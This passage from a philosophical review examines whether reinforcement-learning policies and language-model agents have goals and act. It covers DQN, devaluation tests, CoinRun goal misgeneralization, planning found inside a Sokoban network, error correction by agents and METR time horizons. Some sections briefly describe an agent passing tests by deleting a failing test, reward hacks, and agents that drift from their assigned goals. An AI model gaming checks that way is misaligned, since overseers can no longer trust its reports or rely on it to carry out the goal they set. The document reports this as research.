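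This is a good answer to the claim that every purpose in a mechanism comes from outside it, because nobody connected the bird's state to its avoidance. It is also a strict test. Dretske held that when natural selection has wired a response into an animal, the usefulness of the wiring explains why such animals exist, not why this one responds as it does. Much of a spider's behaviour would then fail the test, although the spider *Portia* tries different vibrations on another spider's web and repeats those that bring the owner closer. Learning in machines raises a further difficulty, since a person may choose what counts as success, as in reinforcement learning.

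Daniel Dennett thought there was no deeper fact for any of these theories to describe. He imagined an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight, puts it into the same state. Nothing inside the machine settles whether it is now mistaking balboas for quarters or correctly detecting balboas, and the only guide is what people use it for. Dennett argued that animals and people are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owner. If so, there may be no final answer to whether the cat at the mousehole wants a mouse or a vole.

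For Dennett, a system has goals if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it will act sensibly on its goals and information. He called this taking the intentional stance. He did not regard the goals as fictions, because the patterns that make the predictions work are real, and someone who tracked only the molecules would miss them. This explains well why we naturally say that the torpedo is after the ship, but it doesn't fully answer Jonas's point. We can also predict a conscript's march from his officers' goal, yet serving that goal still seems different from sharing it. Dennett would have to find that difference in further patterns, such as what the conscript does once the officers have gone.

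### Four cases

The table applies each criterion to a thermostat, a homing torpedo that doesn't learn, a bacterium and a spider. Several of the verdicts follow from the philosophers' criteria, but the philosophers didn't give them themselves.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Torpedo | Bacterium | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman: a motive to act for reasons | No | No | No | No |
| Burge: whole-organism behaviour from central capacities | No | No | Probably | Yes |
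| Buehler: executive control | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Jonas: needs of its own | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: norms from self-maintenance | No | No | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Dretske: a job acquired by learning | No | No | Probably not | Where it has learned |
| Dennett: predictable from its goals | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theories disagree most about bacteria. Fulda argues that philosophers who assume agency requires cognition must call bacteria either automata or thinkers. He thinks neither description fits, because bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but are not open to reasons as thinking agents are. He instead defines agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for behaviour that surroundings offer.

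The torpedo fails six of the seven tests, but not always for the same reason. Engineers could give it a central system that weighs its fuel against several possible targets, which would bring it closer to meeting Buehler's criterion. They could also let it learn from its misses, which might bring it closer to meeting Dretske's. Neither change would give it needs, and it would have to rebuild itself from materials it found in the sea before it closely resembled the bacterium. Even then, it would fail Burge's criterion unless it had become an organism.

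None of the criteria, as stated in the table, mentions experience. A critic can therefore call the torpedo a mere mechanism because it lacks the required coordination, learning or self-maintenance, and an engineer can try to answer by adding what is missing. The zombie that hails a taxi has all three. It coordinates its movements, learns from bad meals and will starve if it doesn't eat, so if it isn't acting, the reason can't be that it lacks a feature listed in the table.

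Jonas would have found this statement of his view too bare. He thought that perceiving and moving do not amount to having a purpose, even in something that must eat to survive. An animal that sees distant prey has to keep pursuing it until it catches up, and Jonas thought felt desire sustains the pursuit. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he attributed a trace of inner life even to the simplest organisms, so in his view a bacterium has a goal partly because it has that inner life.

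Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde explain goals without appealing to feeling. A bacterium that runs out of sugar will fall apart, which is bad for it as drought is bad for a tree, and it regulates its swimming to find more. Jonas's defenders can reply that the bacterium needs sugar but doesn't yet want it. To make this more than a choice of words, they have to show that regulated pursuit of what one needs is not enough for having a goal. The contrast between animals and servomechanisms can't show this, because a servomechanism has neither feelings nor needs.

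## Whether reinforcement-learning policies control what they do

Engineers decide in advance how a homing torpedo will steer, but in reinforcement learning they let a system try actions and score the results with a number called the reward. The system's policy maps what it observes to what it does, and training changes the policy so that the system collects more reward over time. States inside a learned policy may meet Dretske's condition of having acquired their function through learning, even though a person chose the reward.

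Researchers routinely call such systems agents, but the label is not evidence of agency. The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* notes that researchers were using the term by 1995, before deep learning. Their choice was not based on finding anything like agency in neural networks.

### Learning what pays off later

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents in a minimal sense, and supports this by comparing two networks. AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, gives an answer for each training image and then receives the correct label. DQN, which plays Atari video games, receives the pixels on the screen and the change in the score, but is never told which move would have been right. Its moves also affect what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answers have no effect on the next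 image.

A move that scores nothing may still be necessary for a high score later. DQN therefore estimates the value of each action in each situation, which is the total reward likely to follow. After a move, training shifts the estimate by part of the following error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the move just made, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best move in the new situation. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key gives no reward but leads to a door worth 10 points. If *γ* is 0.9 and the key's estimated value is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimated value rises. The same process can then raise the estimated value of walking towards the key.

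Butlin calls the result of reinforcement learning instrumental behaviour, in which a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode. He thinks minimal agency requires both this and the kind of learning Dretske described. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since it learns to answer "panda" through an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

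Butlin's distinction is plausible, but it depends on how a system learned. Suppose engineers train a second network on examples of DQN's moves until it makes the same move as DQN on every possible screen. It would collect the same keys and open the same doors, although the consequences of its moves never affected its training. Butlin could deny that the copy is an agent, but agency would then depend on a difference that no longer affects anything the network does. He could also say that the copy inherits its agency from DQN, but he would then need to explain how.

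### The devaluation test

DQN is model-free because its design includes no component for predicting the outcomes of its moves. It repeats what has led to reward. A model-based system predicts the outcomes of possible actions, assigns them values and searches for the best course. Psychologists draw a parallel distinction between habit and goal-directed control, which requires more than the kind of goal-directed behaviour a thermostat shows.

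Psychologists can tell the two apart by making an outcome less valuable. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets. Other rats were also made ill, but at times unconnected with the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered no pellets, and the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others.

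The lever had to deliver nothing during the test so that the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now produced something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought pellets and that pellets were bad. A rat with only a strengthened habit of pressing would have pressed as much as the comparison rats did. López, Soto and Bura (2016) report the suggestion that long training makes pressing habitual and insensitive to such changes, but they also cite a study that disputes this.

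A small grid world of five squares in a row shows why the two kinds of system differ. A system starts in the middle and cannot turn back once it has chosen a direction. The left end has cheese worth 10, and the right end has grapes worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left from the start is worth 9 and going right is worth 5.4, so after training both systems go left.

Now the cheese loses all its value. In the model-based system, the value of cheese changes to 0. The model still predicts that going left leads to cheese, so the system compares 0 with 5.4 and goes right on the next run. The model-free system stores only values for moves, with no separate value for cheese, so it must run to the cheese again before those values start to fall. The table assumes that each correction removes half the error.

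| Run after the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Model-free system | Model-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.4 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 9 | 5.4 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 6.75 | 5.4 | Left | Right |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | Right | Right |

The first run lowers only the value of the last step before the cheese, from 10 to 5. The value of the first step begins to fall during the second run, when that step leads to a square that now has a lower value. The model-free system therefore makes three useless trips.

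This test shows whether the current value of an outcome can change what a system does without further trial and error. A system that fails it may still be acting, just as a woman who absent-mindedly drives to her old office is still driving. For a similar reason, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) compares model-free behaviour with fast, habitual human thinking.

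### Reasons and degrees

Butlin's 2023 article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about model-based systems. According to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin holds that these systems act for reasons, because they represent facts that favour their actions, given their goals, and choose on that basis. In the grid world, one such fact is that going right leads to grapes.

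Dung thinks this amounts only to goal-directed control. Motor representations in a person's brain may also calculate outcomes without her acting on reasons of her own. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, which it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He presents these conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. They would be hard to defend as necessary, since the rats apparently pressed less because they had come to dislike the pellets, and presumably never considered whether this was a good reason.

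Dung measures agency along five dimensions: acting for reasons, goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning. A system such as DQN is autonomous to some degree, because it has learned how to play and keeps playing without anyone prompting each move. It has little efficacy, because it affects only a virtual world. It can plan minimally, in that it has learned to do things for the sake of later reward. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes also has little efficacy, but she scores highly on the other four dimensions.

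Scoring DQN on Dung's five dimensions of agency describes it better than a simple yes or no, but it doesn't settle which dimensions matter for saying that DQN itself makes a move. None of the five includes experience. Dung wants researchers to be able to assess agency without first finding out what is conscious, and he leaves open whether a being without experience could score highly on all five.

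### Where the goal sits

The reward function is used to train the policy. After training, engineers can fix the policy and stop calculating the reward, and DQN will play as well as before. The reward therefore does not guide a fixed policy from one move to the next.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained policies to play the game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Policies trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, often steered the character competently to the end of the level and missed the coin when it was placed elsewhere. This happened less often with policies trained on levels where the coin was sometimes placed at random.

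Later work found ways to avoid the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, then placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The new policy could find coins throughout the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a system that trained only with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. The paper reports that it generalised correctly to the coin.

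The original policy again raises Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals. Its behaviour during training was consistent with pursuing the coin, heading for the wall or moving right. Its behaviour when the coin was moved is evidence against the first, but distinguishing the other two would require levels that do not end on the right.

The policy's training and its behaviour also suggest different goals. Only the coin ever triggered the reward, so a theorist who derives goals from learning could say that the policy aims at the coin and keeps making a mistake, while one who looks at behaviour will say that it aims at the end of the level and usually succeeds. The same choice arose with the bent thermostat. For control, though, behaviour matters more, because a policy that runs past the coin does not reliably get the character to the coin, whatever the training was for.

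### Plans inside a model-free network

"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a system, not everything it may have learned. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a model-free network that plays Sokoban. The player in this game pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. By their definition, a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

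They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular feature from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, so the network had apparently already computed much of the route.

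Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers kept the player still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They designed 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and rotated and reflected these to make 200. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for a step onto the long one. They did the same for the route of a box in another 200 levels. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers, counting a level as a success if the player solved it by the longer route.

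| Route altered | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

This is good evidence that the network's representations of its route help to produce its moves. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces an impossible route with a longer one that works. The interventions changed the route but not the value of the destination, so they don't show that the network would pass a devaluation test. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

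### What a versatile policy must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about policies that also take a goal as input. If such a policy does well enough at a wide range of goals with several stages, anyone who can query it can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone. To do this, they give the policy either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Similarly, one could work out how biased a woman thinks a coin is by offering her bets on the number of heads and noting which she takes.

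Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, *n* the largest number of stages in a goal, and *δ* the policy's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible policy. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* is 0.5 and the policy is optimal for goals with up to 51 stages, the estimate is within √(0.5/50) = 0.1 of the truth. If *δ* is 0.5, the same accuracy requires goals with up to 101 stages. But a policy that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about these probabilities.

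The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, in which the system can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed environments. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the policy failed completely at some goals.

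The result does not apply directly to the CoinRun policy, which takes no goal as an input. It also does not show that a versatile policy uses the model to choose its actions. Someone could infer the times of the tides from when a fisherman goes out, even if the fisherman only follows a timetable his father wrote. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of one's actions as the essential property of agency, but a policy does not have this ability merely because an outsider can extract the information from it.

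### Choosing a frame of reference

Some researchers doubt that this question has a single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system has agency only relative to a set of commitments, which they call a reference frame. They adapt Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency and hold that applying each one requires the observer to make a choice.

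One could draw the boundary of a game-playing system around its whole network or only the last few layers. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts, because it does different things on different screens, but not if we think of it as a rule that always gives the same output for the same input. Attributing goals to the system requires a further commitment, because any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere.

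Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't support that. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we measure speed relative to the road, it isn't up to us which of two cars is faster. Some frames also predict better than others. Someone who assumes that the CoinRun policy is pursuing the coin will make bad predictions as soon as the coin moves. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one way to choose a frame. Their argument is more convincing about adaptivity, because people may agree on everything a fixed policy does and still disagree about whether it is adaptive.

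### The four criteria applied

The table applies the four accounts of purpose and action to policies that are already trained and no longer changing.

| Criterion | Stored action values, as in DQN | Learned plans, as in the Sokoban network | Explicit model and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Usually met | Met | Met if it searches again after each move |
| Guidance | Adjusts, but ownership is unclear | Adjusts, but ownership is unclear | Adjusts, but ownership is unclear |
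| Control | Often reliable, but no clear plan-state | Met if the plan is the system's own | Met if the plan is the system's own |
| Selection | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

Reinforcement learning involves feedback during both training and use, but only feedback during use makes a fixed policy's behaviour purposeful. In training, the error in DQN's estimates changes the policy. In use, each move changes the next screen, which affects the next move. If someone pushed the CoinRun character backwards, it would presumably run to the end of the level again, as the 1943 analysis requires. In a game that never varies, a policy that had only memorised a series of button presses could get a perfect score without correcting anything.

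Frankfurt's contrast between an agent and a mechanism inside her is difficult to apply here. A game-playing system consists of little besides its policy, so it is harder to object that only a part of the system is doing the guiding, as one can with the mechanism that controls a person's pupils. But it is also harder to say that there is an agent at all.

Shepherd's account separates the policies more clearly. In the grid world, the stored value of 9 for going left represents neither the cheese nor a way of getting to it. A system with only such values has no plan-state, so it lacks control in Shepherd's sense however often it succeeds. The Sokoban network represents a route. Altering that representation changed the player's moves, which would not have happened if it were only a forecast of them, so the network seems close to representing the route as something to be done. A model-based system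 that selects a series of steps because they lead to grapes is a clearer case of this. However, the plan must also belong to an agent, and Shepherd's doubt about chess computers applies here too.

All these systems select one of many possible responses, but Wu holds that an intention normally biases the selection. The closest counterpart to an intention is the goal that Richens and colleagues give a policy as an input. Given a different goal, the policy may respond differently to the same situation, much as Yarbus's viewers looked at different places when given new instructions. DQN learns one game at a time and has no such input. Wu also requires a subject with mental states, and neither a high score nor a decoded plan shows that a game-playing network is such a subject.

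## Whether language-model agents guide what they do

Unlike DQN, a language-model agent receives its goal in words. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues, and further training makes its continuations more useful. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it inside an ordinary program that carries out some of what it writes. The model receives a task and writes a command, such as to open a file or click a button. The program executes the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command.

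*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) expresses this loop as a policy that selects each action based on the goal and the record of all earlier actions and observations. The goal stays the same while the record grows at every step.

### One failed test

Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a function that averages a list of numbers, so that it passes all 12 of its tests.

| Step | What happens | Place in the loop |
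|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request reaches the model | Goal |
| 2 | The model writes a command to run the tests, and 11 pass. The twelfth reports that the function crashed on an empty list when it should have returned 0 | Error |
| 3 | The model writes a line that returns 0 for an empty list, and the program saves it | Correction |
| 4 | The model runs the tests again, and all 12 pass | No error left |

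A thermostat has its setting, thermometer and switch in one box, but when a language-model agent corrects a function, the equivalent parts are separate. The request contains the goal. The testing software detects the error by comparing what the function did with what it should have done. The model supplies the correction, but another program has to save it.

The model could also have removed the error by deleting the twelfth test. An observer who knew only how many tests were failing couldn't tell whether the system's goal was a working function or a report with no failures, which is Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faces this problem in practice. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers check its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a system gets a passing score without doing the task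 as intended.

### The model or the whole system

The model alone is a poor candidate for the agent. Its trained connections normally stay fixed while it works, and it retains nothing between calls, so the program has to supply any earlier information again. The same model may be fixing code for one person while it books a flight for another, so if the model were the agent, it would be pursuing thousands of unrelated goals at once. The whole system, made up of the model, the program, the tools and the growing record, is a better candidate because it has one task and some means of carrying it out.

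Even if the surrounding program only passes text back and forth, any action may still be the whole system's rather than the model's. When a woman hails a taxi, her brain largely controls her arm, but she is still the one who hails it.

It is harder to say whether there is one system or two. In some of the experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), one model carries out the first 30 steps of a task, and a different model then takes over with the full record. If the record and the task make it the same agent, that agent has changed its model, but if the model matters more, a second agent has inherited the first one's work. We would have to decide this before saying whether an early mistake was the later agent's own.

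### Errors that lead to more errors

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. This chance falls to one half after 69 steps when *p* is 0.99, and after 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to show that a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. They then test whether the error rate stays constant.

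In one experiment, models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly.

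The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which they controlled the proportion of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The scoring checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so earlier mistakes didn't in themselves lower its score. Larger models did better with a long, error-free record, but even the largest models that answered directly got worse after seeing errors.

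Errors made further errors more likely, which is the reverse of negative feedback. This may be because a language model learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so it tends to follow wrong totals with more wrong totals.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect by working independently of their past mistakes, without detecting them. That would remove a harmful feedback loop without adding one that corrects errors.

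### Correcting mistakes

In the running-total task, a model gets no signal that it has made a mistake, but an agent using a computer can often see that something has gone wrong. Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They corrected 54.8% of errors in one set of tasks, which included desktop programs, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks.

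The median correction took two steps in the first set and three in the second, though the slowest took 78. In one example, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's page to resume the search.

In 172 of the 725 cases, the record contained no sign that the agent had recognised its mistake. This doesn't count against feedback or guidance, since people also correct a reach without noticing that the target has moved. But local corrections may not be enough to finish a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected only some and 21% when they corrected none. The 60% figure may partly reflect easier tasks, in which mistakes are also easier to fix.

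Weaker systems do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps in tests of tool use. Training on examples of recovery can help. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a model solved 13.8% of a set of computer tasks in at least one of three attempts after training on successful runs, and 24.5% after training on the same amount of text from runs that recovered from errors.

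How well agents correct their errors depends largely on whether they are told about them. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. Without error messages, they struggled with multi-stage tasks and overlooked details they had read earlier. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, notes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they try to correct it without outside feedback, and can make it worse.

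Agents can also avoid errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorted successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. The agent repaired an error in 39% to 44% of the successes, depending on its training, and anticipated the pitfall in the rest.

### Keeping to a goal

An agent that corrects its mistakes may still stop pursuing the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each model then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no direct order to change.

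The drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent invests in line with its instructions under this pressure than without it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits, each model's average score over 20 runs was between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to minimise emissions, the averages were between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that they had only one goal and should ignore the other consideration greatly reduced drift.

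Agents did worse when they had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong investments in 240 runs of this kind, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell those it already held.

Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's side of the record with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense examples. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations they tested were not statistically significant.

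Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and 10 runs per condition. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift during 30 steps of pressure. But several drifted after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 consistently held to the assigned goal.

In another test, the researchers rewrote the original instructions partway through, changing the goal from profits to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, though a version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering switched reliably. This is evidence that the stated goal helps cause some of these systems' behavior, as a plan-state must. For the others, the record of their earlier actions apparently outweighed the new instruction.

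### Planning a rhyme

These experiments do not show whether a model represents what it is about to do. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that internal activity corresponding to possible rhymes, including "rabbit", was present before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

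Altering the representation altered the output, as with the routes in the Sokoban network. The model seems to have had a goal and composed a line that led to it. But a line of verse is only a few words long, and a plan-state must include a way of reaching the goal, while a rhyme word specifies only where to finish.

An agent repairing software may write a list of steps, which comes closer to what Shepherd has in mind. But an agent can write a plan and not follow it. To find out whether the plan guides the work, someone would have to change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

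### Time horizons and degrees of control

METR's time horizon and Shepherd's measure of control are both based on success rates. Shepherd keeps the plan fixed and varies the circumstances, whereas METR varies the tasks. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it. For each AI system, it then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success on a task to that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

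GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50%, and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

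*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update with longer and more open-ended tasks, describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update also found weaknesses where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

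A horizon of a week refers to tasks that take a person a week, not to how long the system works. AI systems are often several times faster. METR's established tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR warns that the systems it tests do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

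Time horizons are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

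A 50% horizon also hides the kind of variation that Shepherd thinks a profile of control should show. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So its degree of control wasn't 50% on each task, just as Frankie's pooled home-run rate wasn't his rate in each set of circumstances.

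METR runs each system six times on each task. This is closer to Shepherd's test because the goal stays the same, but the starting conditions also stay largely the same. Measuring control in his sense would require varying the files, the tools or the faults in the program while keeping the goal the same.

Success alone doesn't show that a system has a plan-state. A program that stored the correct repair for every test could achieve a very long horizon without representing any repair as something to be done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The ability to adapt is more informative than the length of the horizon, since a store of fixed answers couldn't adapt, but it doesn't show how a system represents its goal.

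### Whether behaviour is enough

In May 2026, IVADO, a Canadian consortium for AI research, held a symposium on what it takes for an AI system to be an agent. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports sharp disagreement. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. On this view, they behave like agents but lack the capacities that make agency possible.

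Hattiangadi is right that similar behaviour can have different causes. But knowing that a system is statistical doesn't show how it reproduces the patterns in its training text. A model trained only on text might have learned to choose a rhyme in advance, and we have to look inside it to find out.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. On this view, a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour, so Hattiangadi's contrast between behaving as if one had desires and really having them is much harder to draw. But some behaviour is hard to fit to a single interpretation. After a long period of minimising emissions, several of Menon's models invested new money in the most profitable companies, as instructed, but kept the low-emission shares they should have sold. It is not obvious that they wanted either profits or low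 emissions.

Cases like this are important in Shea's *Representation and Agency*. He notes that theories based on behaviour already require some coherence, because we can attribute goals to a system only if its behaviour forms a pattern. A theory based on real internal representations does not, since a system could contain many goal representations that undermine one another. Shea therefore thinks such a theory should count mechanisms for coherence as an important dimension of agency. People need these mechanisms too. Someone at a buffet who wants both to eat a lot and to impress his friends will achieve neither if he keeps changing how much each matters.

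Shea's proposal identifies a problem that a long record of successes might hide. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can come to dominate the overall task, as when a component that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones. Each rejection may look reasonable given the checker's goal, but together they defeat the system's purpose. However, coherence alone can't make a system an agent, because a thermostat never works against itself and still isn't an agent.

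Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. A model does not produce or maintain itself, so it fails Barandiaran's condition of individuality. It also doesn't generate its own norms, and it is only partly the source of its interactions. At the symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency. Putting a model in a loop with tools makes it a more active source of its interactions, but failing a test still doesn't threaten its existence.

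Others at the symposium also pointed out that people assign these systems their goals, but pursuing an assigned goal can still be something one does oneself, as the conscript's march is. Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape their goals. He distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals adaptively, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds reflection on them. A language-model agent might then have minimal agency, while it remains disputed whether it has intentional agency.

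At the symposium, Tegan Maharaj argued that the kinds of agency that matter for governing AI do not require experience, and that technical measures such as long-term planning and flexibility can track degrees of them. This seems reasonable for deciding which systems need oversight, but a system could need oversight without performing actions in the philosophical sense.

### Feedback, guidance, control and selection

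A language-model agent meets the 1943 criterion of negative feedback when something else, such as a failed test, reports its errors. The report changes what the agent does next in a way that removes the error. This conclusion is fairly secure even though agents leave many errors uncorrected, because a patient with a damaged cerebellum also uses feedback when lifting a glass of water and still spills it. The conclusion is much less secure when the agent has to detect the error by itself.

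Guidance is harder to assess, because a language-model agent can often adjust what it does only between steps. If it runs a command that deletes the wrong files, it may not detect the mistake until the files are gone. A single command is then like the snake's strike, which can't be corrected once it starts, but the agent may still guide the series of commands. Like Frankfurt's coasting driver, it could do this without making any corrections, as long as it was ready to make them if needed. The evidence on corrections suggests that better systems are often ready in this way. Whether the adjustments are the system's own is far more uncertain, as it was for game-playing policies.

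Language-model agents probably have control in Shepherd's sense on short, well-specified tasks, if they are agents at all. They succeed reliably, and changing the stated goal changes what many of them do. On longer tasks, it is less clear that a single plan keeps guiding their behaviour, because the record of earlier steps can start to guide it instead. Butlin's and Dung's accounts of agency would be easier to satisfy. Wong's call for evidence from both architecture and behaviour would also be easier to meet, now that researchers can partly examine how models plan.

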